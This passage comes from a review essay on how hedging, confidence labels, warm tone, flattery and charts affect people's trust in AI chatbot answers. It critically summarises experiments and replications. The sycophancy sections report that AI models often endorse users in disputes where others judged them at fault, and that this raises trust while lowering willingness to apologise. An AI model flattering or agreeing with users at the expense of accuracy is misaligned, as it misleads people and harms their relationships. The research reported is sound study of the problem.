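The people without an AI were the most accurate, and they finished faster than those who saw unhedged answers. About 93% of them based their answers on their own internet searches, compared with 19% of the people who saw unhedged answers, so the AI had largely replaced a method that worked better.

Kim and colleagues can't say for certain why the first person worked better. Marketing research they cite found the opposite pattern, with personal hedges ("I feel like...") persuading people more than impersonal ones ("It feels like..."). In their own experiment, the two kinds of hedge differed significantly only in how much people wanted to use the system afterwards, which was lower with first-person hedges. One participant in that group complained that the AI was "very non-committal". A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a reason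 to avoid the kind of hedge that seemed to help users most.

People also differ in how they interpret a chatbot's expressions of doubt. Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot?* describes a student project with 24 participants. Most seem to have found confident answers more credible, but some distrusted a chatbot that sounded too sure of itself, and others thought it more honest when it admitted uncertainty.

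### Confidence labels

A system can also state its confidence separately, in a label or a percentage. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested both in *When Should I Trust This?*, with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Below the answer, the screenshot showed a confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or nothing. A sixth version combined source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check.

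| Rated accuracy of the answer (1–5) | |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.78 |
| Wrong answers | 3.63 |
| Answers marked high confidence | 3.77 |
| Answers marked low confidence | 3.62 |

Marking an answer as high confidence raised its rating by 0.15 points, about as much as being right did. The effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so the marking made wrong answers more believable too. A wrong answer marked high confidence should therefore have scored about the same as a right answer marked low confidence, much like Radboud University's eloquent and curt chatbots. All of these averages are well above the middle of the scale, so even people who had just read that the AI had low confidence mostly thought its answer was fairly accurate.

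The form of the indicator had little effect on trust. Before people learned whether the answer was right, confidence labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages did, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations respectively. Warren and colleagues note that answers with an indicator often did no better than answers without one. Participants looked at a screenshot and had no decision to make, which may have kept the effects small.

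The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was right. After that, trust no longer differed significantly between the types of indicator, and people trusted right answers 1.9 standard deviations more than wrong ones, up from 0.08 before. Chatbot users are rarely told whether an answer is right, so the small effects measured before this step are the ones that apply to ordinary use.

Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when the answer turned out to be wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. Warren and colleagues report that it fell furthest when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence label. They suggest that a confident mistake breaks an expectation the label created, and that developers should therefore err on the side of low confidence. But people who saw a high-confidence label may have started with more trust to lose.

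A confidence label can't help people much if they disagree about what it means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, who all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how much of the answer came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings within one interview.

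If 85% is the chance that an answer is right, about one such answer in seven is wrong, so an important one is worth checking. Someone who takes the figure to mean that the AI has already checked the answer will see no need. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% considered it important to know when an AI lacks confidence in its health advice, yet asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked answers.

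### Better judgement or less trust in everything

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the same people also saw both hedged and unhedged answers. In the group with general hedges, people agreed with 70.9% of the AI's hedged answers and 84.7% of its unhedged ones, but their accuracy was almost identical, at 70.3% and 69.4%. Since half of the AI's answers were wrong, the hedges must have reduced agreement with right and wrong answers by about the same amount.

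Random hedges should have that effect. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting an answer means choosing the other one, which is correct only if the first was wrong. Suppose a hedge makes people reject an extra share r of answers, regardless of whether they are right, and a share w of the hedged answers are wrong. Accuracy on those answers then changes by r(2w − 1), so it rises only if more than half of them are wrong. With r at 14%, accuracy rises by 5.6 points if 70% of the hedged answers are wrong and falls by 5.6 points if only 30% are. Hedging can improve decisions if a system reserves it for answers that are probably wrong. The older studies that Kim and colleagues cite found that language models' expressions of doubt were a poor guide to their accuracy. The orange highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment had a better basis, because it marked statements that other sources disputed.

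The formula leaves out checking, which lets people reject wrong answers without rejecting right ones. In the group with first-person hedges, people said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. They based their final decision on the AI's answer 57.4% of the time when it was hedged and 73.2% of the time when it wasn't. Thirteen people across the two hedged groups wrote that the hedges had prompted them to search for themselves.

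Checking the hedged answers doesn't fully explain the gain in accuracy, though. People in the first-person group got 73.6% of questions right even when the AI's answer had no hedge, compared with 63.9% for people who never saw hedges. Seeing some hedges may have made them warier of the whole system, or the group may have contained more careful people by chance. Wariness made sense with an AI that was wrong half the time. But people who get about 74% right by searching for themselves, as the group without an AI did, would do better to follow an AI that is right 90% of the time.

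Hedging may also fail to prompt the people who most need to check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended on their own characteristics, and that some always checked while others never did. Kim and colleagues' participants also differed so much in whether they opened the AI's links that the planned statistical analysis failed for one of the hedged groups. In the other hedged group, people were no more likely to open a link when the answer was hedged.

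## Does a warm, emotional or flattering tone raise acceptance?

Besides hedging or sounding confident about its answer, an AI can choose words that are about the person asking. Researchers have studied at least four ways of doing this, and they often use "warmth" or "sycophancy" to mean more than one of them.

Suppose someone tells an AI that they're nervous about a quiz tomorrow and that they think Mercury is the hottest planet. A conversational reply would sound like chat ("So, Mercury! It's right next to the Sun"). An empathetic reply would respond to their feelings ("Quizzes are stressful, but you'll be fine"). A complimentary reply would praise them ("You clearly know your planets"). An agreeing reply would tell them they're right.

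An AI can add chat, empathy and compliments to any answer, so they are framing. Agreement changes the answer itself, because an AI agreeing with someone who believed the answer was Venus would have to say Venus. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, covers both compliments and agreement. If one study finds that sycophancy raises trust and another finds that it lowers trust, they may have tested different things.

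### What persuasion research predicts

Older research gives reasons to expect a warm tone to raise acceptance. In Chaiken's experiment, a friendly manner helped persuade students who had little reason to think hard. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) reviews studies in which people put more trust in others who shared their opinions, and responded about as well to compliments from a computer as to those from a person.

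An AI that agrees with people also gives them no reason to resist. According to the psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, people become irritated and resist when they feel that someone is trying to control what they think.

Emotional language should matter most to people who are already emotionally involved, as anecdotes did in Freling and colleagues' review.

However, people may discount friendliness if they recognise it as a tactic. Sun and Wang suggest that one friendly cue may seem sincere, but several together can make people suspect a motive.

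Earlier studies of chatbots had mixed results. Yazan and colleagues cite one in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was worse, and another in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) cites a study of medical advice at home in which it made no significant difference whether the AI's manner was empathetic or rational.

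### Chatty answers about health

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar report that people found false health claims more credible when an AI gave them in a more conversational style. The 477 participants were told they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

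Liao and Sundar explain this by the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical, can't detect emotions and can't make subjective judgments. People were less likely to think of the AI this way when it chatted. That explains why the AI seemed less cold, but not why its claim about ginger would seem truer, since the claim doesn't involve emotions or subjective judgment. People may have formed a better impression of the AI in general, which made them more inclined to believe what it told them.

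The experiment also tested ways of checking the answer. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group had to click a verification button before going on, a third could click one if they wanted to, and a fourth had neither icon nor button. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the option clicked it.

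That rate is high compared with Kim and colleagues' experiment on sources, in which most people never opened one. The difference may be because clicking a button takes less effort than reading a source, and because some of Liao and Sundar's claims were strange enough to make people want to check them.

As in Ding and colleagues' study, people who choose to check may already have doubts. The compulsory button avoids this problem because sceptical and trusting people alike had to click it. But McVerry does not separate the people who had to click from those who chose to, so part of the drop in trust may reflect doubts people already had.

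Every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. A good verification tool should also raise trust in true answers, which this experiment could not test.

### A warm chatbot with other sources at hand

While Liao and Sundar measured credibility after a single reply, Yazan and colleagues measured decisions and let people check the answers wherever they liked. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and half of its suggestions were wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

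Some participants used a neutral chatbot and others a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same answers in emotional language with emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Because the warm chatbot combined conversational style, emotion and a compliment, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

| Chatbot's answer | Effect of warmth on the odds of agreeing | p-value |
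|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Multiplied by 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Right | Multiplied by 1.9 | 0.057 |
| All answers together | Multiplied by 1.6 | 0.077 |

The estimated increase in agreement from warmth was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the increase for wrong answers because only that result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, though the result for right answers only just misses it. If warmth had an effect, it probably increased acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally.

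The size of the effect is very uncertain. For someone with a 40% chance of following a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, the estimate implies a 58% chance with the warm one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 72%. The analysis also adjusts for participants' general trust in chatbots, which the researchers asked about only after the task. If the warm chatbot raised that trust, the adjustment would hide part of its effect.

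People agreed more with the warm chatbot's wrong answers, but their accuracy on those questions did not fall significantly. Each question had four options, so some of the people the warm chatbot persuaded might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

Warmth also made no significant difference to whether people looked at other sources. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth had its effect later, when people had found conflicting sources and had to decide which to believe. That is plausible, but the browser extension recorded only which pages people opened, not what they read there.

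Only seven people mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Three liked it and four didn't, including one who wrote that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth influenced the others subconsciously. But the others may have left it out because the tone seemed normal to them. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

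### The same argument in different tones

Okoso and colleagues tested a wider range of tones on three tasks. In the first, 292 people rated how much they wanted to see invented films. In the second, 338 people rated how far they agreed with proposals on controversial topics such as school uniforms. In the third, 215 people predicted how likely a defendant was to commit another crime.

Everyone rated the same items three times, first with no explanation, then with an AI's explanation in a neutral tone, and finally with the same explanation in a randomly chosen tone. That tone could be formal, authoritative, humorous, romantic (only for the films) or casual (only for the other tasks). Some people got the neutral tone again as a comparison.

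Tone had a clear effect only on the controversial topics, where humour moved people away from the AI's position, which was always in favour of the proposal. In one humorous version, the AI compared cancelling student loans to giving graduates "a financial spa day". The effect of the casual tone did not differ significantly from that of the neutral one, so informality alone didn't seem to put people off.

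In the film task, the romantic tone came closest to an emotional appeal, with phrases such as "set your heart aflame". Overall, tone had no significant effect on people's interest in the films. One person gave higher ratings because the language was richer, while another found it overdone and lost interest. Older people tended to lower their ratings after the romantic version and raise them after the formal one. Both correlations were about 0.31 in size and just significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

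Tone didn't affect how much people changed their predictions about defendants either, although it had some effect on their confidence. One participant said the casual explanation "felt more human and trustworthy", but another thought it was inappropriate for such a serious subject.

Okoso and colleagues suggest that tone matters more when an AI gives a second opinion than when it acts as an assistant or an expert. But the three tasks differed in many other ways, including how personal the judgments were. The study probably also understates the effect of tone, since people who rate the same film three times in half an hour may just repeat their last rating.

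The design also made the change of tone conspicuous. Someone who reads a sober argument for cancelling student debt and then the same argument with jokes may wonder why the AI is joking. A person who saw only the humorous version might react differently. But participants in Fan and colleagues' study saw each explanation in just one tone, and a neutral tone still mostly did better than flattery and empathy. Seeing the same argument in more than one tone therefore can't be the only reason that lively tones do poorly.

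### Compliments from a chatbot that takes the user's side

In these experiments, the AI took the same position whatever the user thought. Sun and Wang varied whether the AI adapted its position to the user's and, separately, whether it gave compliments. In their experiment, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes on average. The chatbot always began with a balanced overview and then asked for the person's opinion. It then gave half of the participants only arguments that supported their opinion, and kept presenting both sides to the rest. Within each group, it praised some people with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" and stayed neutral with the others.

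Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Perceived authenticity | Kept presenting both sides | Took the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Compliments | 4.03 | 3.55 |

With a neutral tone, the chatbot seemed more authentic when it took the person's side than when it didn't, but with compliments it seemed less authentic when it took their side. Neither effect is statistically significant on its own (they are 1.3 and 1.7 standard errors), but the difference between them is.

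Sun and Wang conclude that people trust a chatbot less when it changes its stance while complimenting them, but more when it changes its stance in a neutral tone. They infer this from how authentic people found the chatbot, because those who found it more authentic also trusted it more. They don't report average trust for the four versions. Based on the published figures, the loss of authenticity would lower trust in a flattering chatbot's competence by only about 0.09 points on a seven-point scale.

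Other effects increased trust. People felt less irritation and resistance when the chatbot took their side, as reactance theory predicts, and Sun and Wang estimate that this raised trust in its competence by 0.25 points. Compliments made the chatbot seem more like a social companion, which raised the same kind of trust by 0.16 points. These estimates overlap, so they shouldn't be added together, but the chatbot that both flattered people and took their side may have been no less trusted overall.

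Participants also rated the flattering chatbot only slightly higher than the neutral one for qualities such as warmth and encouragement (4.97 versus 4.81). As in Yazan and colleagues' study, the "neutral" version already seemed quite friendly.

The written comments are more clear-cut. Of the people whose chatbot praised them and took their side, 26 expressed scepticism, which is nearly half if the four groups were equal in size. One compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Some people whose chatbot took their side in a neutral tone thought this meant they had argued well. One man noticed that it was agreeing with him but didn't think it had been programmed to, and wrote, "I think I was making good points".

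People's opinions of self-driving cars did not change significantly overall. Among people who used a neutral-toned chatbot, 72.9% of those whose chatbot took their side kept or strengthened their original view, compared with 57.1% of those whose chatbot stayed balanced. With about 56 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

### Agreement in personal disputes

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how often AI models side with people in quarrels, where no reference source can settle who was right. The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only posts where other users had voted that the poster had. On average, 11 AI models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

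Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. (An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), covers only two of them, with 1,604 people.) In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or told them they were wrong. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The other varied whether the researchers said that an AI or a person had written it. In the third experiment, people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

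The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after an agreeing reply than after a critical one, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute, style varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
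| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the agreeing replies higher and were more inclined to come back, but they were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. All of these differences are statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues also examined the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeing one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although the dispute was imagined and nobody received the message.

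None of the experiments included a neutral reply, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The figures therefore compare agreement with criticism. Some of the difference in trust may come from people trusting an AI less when it told them they were wrong, rather than trusting it more when it agreed with them.

The replies also differed in content, with critical replies more likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants who became less sure of themselves after reading the other side of a dispute may have been responding to a good argument. The experiments show that the side an AI takes matters, but taking a side changes a reply's content as well as its tone.

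Tone alone mattered much less. A warm, human style had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, and no significant effect of its own on their ratings of the AI.

There was one exception, which resembles Sun and Wang's result. Agreement raised trust in the AI's integrity by 0.61 points, which appears to be the effect for machine-like replies. The warm style reduced this effect by 0.57 points, to almost nothing. The confidence interval for that reduction runs from about zero to 1.14 points, so the reduction could be much smaller. If the reduction is real, agreement raised trust in the AI's integrity only when the AI didn't also sound friendly.

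People who believed a person wrote the reply trusted its author more than those who believed an AI wrote it, by 0.56 points for competence and 1.09 for integrity. But replies that agreed with them changed their view of the dispute by about the same amount in both groups.

Seeing the adviser as objective made the influence stronger. Participants often called the agreeing models "objective", "fair" or "honest", even though the models had only repeated the participants' own view of the dispute. People who believe machines are impartial may therefore find an AI's agreement more convincing, because they take it as confirmation from a neutral judge.

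### Why flattery lowers trust in some studies and raises it in others

Whether a question is factual or personal can't account for the results. Flattery did poorly on exam questions in Fan and colleagues' study, and agreement did well in personal disputes in Cheng and colleagues' study, which might suggest that people want accuracy on factual questions and comfort on personal ones. But Liao and Sundar's chatty AI gained credibility while giving false medical information, and Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot, which opened every answer with praise, seems if anything to have gained acceptance on factual questions. Sun and Wang also found opposite effects of taking the user's side within a single topic.

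How people respond to flattery may still depend on what they need from the conversation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users complained about constant praise, and one wrote, "Just answer the damn question directly". But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirmation.

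The length of the exchange doesn't explain much either. Cheng and colleagues found similar gains in trust after one reply and after eight turns (0.47 and 0.43 points for competence), and Sun and Wang's flattering chatbot came to seem less authentic during a conversation. Flattery did seem to help the AI advisers in Jones and colleagues' conversations but not Fan and colleagues' single explanations, which would fit the idea that flattery needs time to work.

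Agreement had a smaller effect on how right people felt in the live chat (1.03 points) than in the imagined disputes (2.07 and 1.55 points). Participants in the live chat were discussing their own lives and probably had firmer opinions from the start. The experiments differed in both conversation length and whether people discussed their own lives, so length may have played no part in the smaller effect.

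The difference between praise and agreement explains more. Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and found large effects, while a warm style had little effect. Fan and colleagues varied praise but kept the answer the same, so their flattery praised people without telling them they had been right. An AI also can't agree with someone who has no opinion about an exam question.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because praise did not always reduce trust. In Sun and Wang's experiment, a balanced chatbot seemed at least as authentic when it gave compliments as when its tone was neutral. Several participants liked that the complimentary version acknowledged their views while offering others. Praise reduced trust when the chatbot also took people's side.

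This suggests that the effect depends on whether people notice the flattery and see it as a tactic. Sun and Wang's chatbot gave a balanced overview and then dropped one side of it, so people could see the change, and the compliments suggested a motive. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the replies took the user's side from the beginning, so there was no change to notice, and participants called them objective.

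The Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study also found praise easier to spot than agreement. They recognised praise from stock openings such as "Perfect" or "Fantastic". They had to test for agreement, for example by proposing a bad business idea to see whether ChatGPT would object, rephrasing a question to see whether the answer changed, or comparing its answer with another AI's. These users were already suspicious, so their posts can't show how many people never notice.

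Of the four explanations, noticing the flattery fits the results best, but none of these studies tested it directly. The evidence comes mainly from comments, and people who distrust a chatbot for other reasons may look harder for signs of flattery. A better experiment would give everyone the same agreeing replies, warn a random half that the AI had been instructed to take their side, and measure decisions as well as trust. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people trusted the adviser less when they thought it was an AI, but its agreement influenced them just as much, so a warning might lower people's opinion of the AI without making them less sure they were right.

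## Do charts, highlighting and layout make an answer more believable?

The look of an AI's answer could also persuade people. The wrong answer about Mercury might come with a photograph of the planet, a bar chart of the sunlight that Mercury and Venus receive, or bold type on the word "closest". The photograph is only decoration because it doesn't show how hot the planet is. The chart is informative, although it leaves out Venus's atmosphere. To test whether graphics persuade by appearance alone, researchers often add one to a text that already contains the same facts. Two well-known studies of this kind have not held up well.

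### Brain images

In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) asked 156 students to read three short articles about invented brain studies. Each drew a conclusion that its evidence didn't support, such as that watching television improves arithmetic because both activate the temporal lobe. One article had a picture of a brain with the active area in colour, one had a bar chart of the same result, and one had only text. Students rated, from 1 to 4, how much they agreed that the scientific reasoning made sense. Brain images raised the ratings by about 0.26 standard deviations, while bar charts made no difference.

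In a second experiment, 128 students gave higher ratings to articles with brain images than to articles with equally colourful maps of brain activity. The effect was 0.20 standard deviations, but the published t-value of 1.85 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance. In the third experiment, 108 people read a real BBC article about detecting criminals with brain scans. Those who also saw a brain image agreed more that brain imaging can work as a lie detector, by 0.26 points on a four-point scale, or 0.40 standard deviations.

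*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) repeated the third experiment ten times, with 1,971 people in total, because it had the largest effect. Only one run found a statistically significant increase. When the replications are combined with the original data, the difference is 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). Without the original data, and with each replication weighted by its precision, the difference is about 0.03.

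Written neuroscience had a larger effect than brain images. Michael and colleagues also ran five replications of the experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made poor explanations more satisfying. Combined with the original data, the replications showed an increase of 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (0.23 to 0.57). The BBC article already contained a lot of neuroscience, so the picture may have had little to add. Cayce Hook, who ran another set of experiments with Martha Farah, says in an article by Munoz for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that neuroscience may have special persuasive power, but not necessarily because of the images.

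Farah and Hook also object to the original comparison, according to Vice's *The seductive allure of neuroskepticism*. They argue that a brain image shows where activity occurs better than a bar chart does, so readers had good reason to find it more convincing. McCabe and Castel considered the graphics equivalent because the text already gave the same information. But a reader may grasp a location more easily from a picture than from the words "temporal lobe".

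Brain images may still persuade people in some settings. KNKX (2013), a US public radio station, mentions findings by Schweitzer and colleagues that suggest they can, perhaps when the images are prominent and people have no better way to judge the research. Michael and colleagues also tested only people who read a single article. They did not repeat the first two experiments, in which each student compared several.

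### Charts with two bars

*Looks Like Science, Must Be True!* (Tal, The Jury Expert, 2015) describes the second well-known study, by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University. They told 61 people that a new drug had cut the occurrence of the common cold from 87% to 47%. About half also saw these figures in a two-bar chart. Of the people who saw the chart, 97% believed that the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% of the others. In a second experiment, 56 students rated the drug's effectiveness from 1 to 9, and the average was 5.75 with the chart and 4.66 without it. The chart had more effect on students who agreed more strongly with the statement "I believe in science". Tal concludes that people trust charts because they associate them with science.

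Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, considered another explanation, that the chart helped people understand how well the drug worked. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out by asking the students, about half an hour later, how much the drug reduced illness. But the answer was a round number in the text, so someone could remember it without understanding what it meant.

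Dragicevic and Jansen ran four replications with 623 people. In the first, 87% of people with the chart and 90% of people without it believed that the drug worked. Belief without the chart was already too high to rise by 29 points. Ratings of the drug's effectiveness did have room to rise, but they were no higher with the chart. The second and third replications also found no evidence that the chart increased belief in the drug. Dragicevic and Jansen conclude that, across all four replications, text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less.

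| Addition to the text | Original result | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Brain image | Agreement +0.26 on a four-point scale (108 people) | +0.07, including the original data (1,971 new people) |
| Two-bar chart | 97% believed the drug worked, against 68% without the chart (61 people) | 87% against 90% (123 people) |
| Two-bar chart | Rating of 5.75 out of 9, against 4.66 (56 people) | No evidence of an increase (164 and 176 people) |

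The researchers tested understanding by asking participants to imagine 20 people who would catch a cold without the drug and estimate how many would still catch one with it. In the first replication, the best answer was 11, because 20 × 47/87 is about 10.8. On the study's scale, the typical error was 35% smaller with the chart (95% confidence interval 2% to 56%). But the numbers in that replication's text were spelled out. In the next two, participants without the chart also saw the numbers as digits, and the chart's advantage shrank to 9% and 22%, either of which could be chance. Dragicevic and Jansen conclude that the chart probably helped people understand the data, but only a little.

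Better understanding didn't make people more convinced, probably because those without the chart were as likely to overestimate the drug's effect as to underestimate it. In the first replication, the average answer was 9.2 without the chart and 9.1 with it.

The original effect may exist under narrower conditions. In the second replication, people without a chart already rated their belief in the drug at about 6.5 out of 9, far above the 4.66 in the original experiment, so the two groups of participants clearly differed. Tal reports a further study from the same laboratory, with 111 people, in which one of two charts raised ratings of effectiveness from 6.18 to 7.18. But FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online list of replications, includes only Dragicevic and Jansen's attempt and classes it as failed. Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has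 Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018) also describes a BuzzFeed investigation that found Wansink had manipulated data to get results the media would like, which is another reason to give the replications more weight.

A chart can still mislead with true numbers, just as a text can, because its maker chooses which ones to show. In a reply to Tal, a specialist in courtroom graphics redrew the drug chart to show the people who stayed healthy instead of those who fell ill. The share who stayed healthy rises from 13% to 53%, which the specialist advertises as "300% healthier". Both charts are accurate, but the second makes the drug look far more impressive. Nobody tested the new chart on readers.

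### Written explanations added to charts

Dragicevic and Jansen tested understanding with a question that had a best answer, whereas Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, asked people to rate their own understanding. The study used charts that show what influenced an AI's predictions, such as which details of a patient's record raised the estimated risk of death. Because these charts are hard to read, the researchers had a language model write an explanation for each of seven types, covering uses from credit scoring to finding faulty circuit boards. All 128 participants saw every chart with and without the text, and the set they saw first was chosen at random.

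With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust in the model's prediction rose by 0.26 points, to 4.01. Both averages rose for all seven charts. In an earlier run with 63 people and a different language model, the gains were similar, at 0.43 and 0.30 points. People who rarely used such charts gained the most.

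The researchers did not check whether people read the charts correctly or trusted right predictions more than wrong ones, so neither rating shows whether the trust was deserved. Nearly all of the gain in trust went along with the gain in perceived understanding, but this could happen even if people only felt that they understood the charts. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding.

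The text also described the AI's benefits, because the researchers had told the language model to end each explanation with how the chart helps real users and to mention any improvements in accuracy. The circuit board explanation said that charts like this one had helped inspectors raise their detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That gives people a reason to trust the system even if they still can't read the chart. The circuit board chart also had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points. An experiment could separate these effects by comparing a text that only explains how to read the chart with one that also praises its results.

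### Photographs, tables and bold type

Replications have supported the persuasive effect of decorative pictures more than that of brain images. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes experiments by Newman and colleagues, who showed people trivia such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". People judged more statements true when a picture of the subject, such as macadamia nuts, appeared next to them, although the picture gave no clue to the answer. Researchers call this effect "truthiness" and have replicated it several times.

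A photograph of nuts doesn't look very scientific, so its effect must have a different explanation from Tal's. Michael and colleagues suggest that pictures can bring related knowledge to mind, which makes a statement easier to process (processing fluency) and so makes it seem truer. A brain scan may not help in this way if the reader doesn't know what the frontal lobes are. If this explanation is right, a photograph of Mercury could make the AI's wrong answer seem truer than an elaborate diagram of heat transfer would.

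Text layout can also carry information. In their review, Dragicevic and Jansen report that readers generally do better with tables than with prose when a text contains many numbers. Tables work best for looking up exact values, and charts for estimates and comparisons. In an experiment by Spence, people judged the difference between two numbers about as accurately from a table as from a bar chart, but faster from the chart. If an AI puts the temperatures of eight planets in a table, readers can more easily see that Venus is the hottest. Bold type on "closest to the Sun" only draws attention to a fact the answer already states.

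An experiment on layout needs to keep every word the same and change only the bullet points, headings or bold type. People who turn a paragraph into bullet points tend to drop connecting words such as "because" and "unless", which can change the argument. Fan and colleagues found a clear benefit of visual emphasis only in mathematics, but they combined several kinds of formatting and varied the content too. Asking people which version they prefer wouldn't show whether layout makes an answer more believable, because they may like a formatted answer only for being quicker to read.

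### Marking the uncertain parts

Highlighting can show readers which parts of an answer to doubt. In Li and Aral's experiment, orange highlighting on disputed statements lowered trust. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found that more detailed marking can raise trust instead. They gave 192 Americans, nearly all with a university degree, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web.

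Four groups of 48 people read answers with the same text, but the display of uncertainty differed between groups. One group saw no display of uncertainty. Another saw a bar showing the AI's uncertainty about the answer as a whole. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw uncertain words shaded red, with darker shades for more uncertainty.

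| | No marking | Whole answer | Separate arguments | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers followed | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Right answers followed | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Wrong answers followed | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Discrimination | 31.0 points | 21.5 points | 30.1 points | 31.3 points |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

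Shading single words raised agreement with the AI by 5.6 percentage points (odds ratio 1.62). Agreement rose about equally for right and wrong answers, so discrimination (calculated here from the two rows above it) hardly changed. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The increase in agreement is uncertain because it only just reaches statistical significance, and the researchers compared three displays on about ten measures, which makes a chance finding more likely.

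Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marking reassures people. Readers who see a few red words may infer that the rest of the answer is sound. Unlike Li and Aral's orange highlighting, the red shading showed how likely the model had been to choose each word. That probability can be split between two synonyms even when both state the fact wrongly. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, while others dismissed them as "visual noise".

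The diagram of arguments did not change agreement, but people who saw it checked the answer less. They clicked links less often than people who saw no marking (31.8% versus 55.7%, odds ratio 0.42) and made fewer web searches (24.7% versus 34.2%, odds ratio 0.81). The exact rates are doubtful because one of the paper's confidence intervals for link clicks extends above 100%, which is impossible for a share of questions. The figures may count clicks instead. Still, the drop in checking is consistent with participants' own reports that they used the AI's answer for 74.3% of questions with the diagram and 67.5% without any marking.

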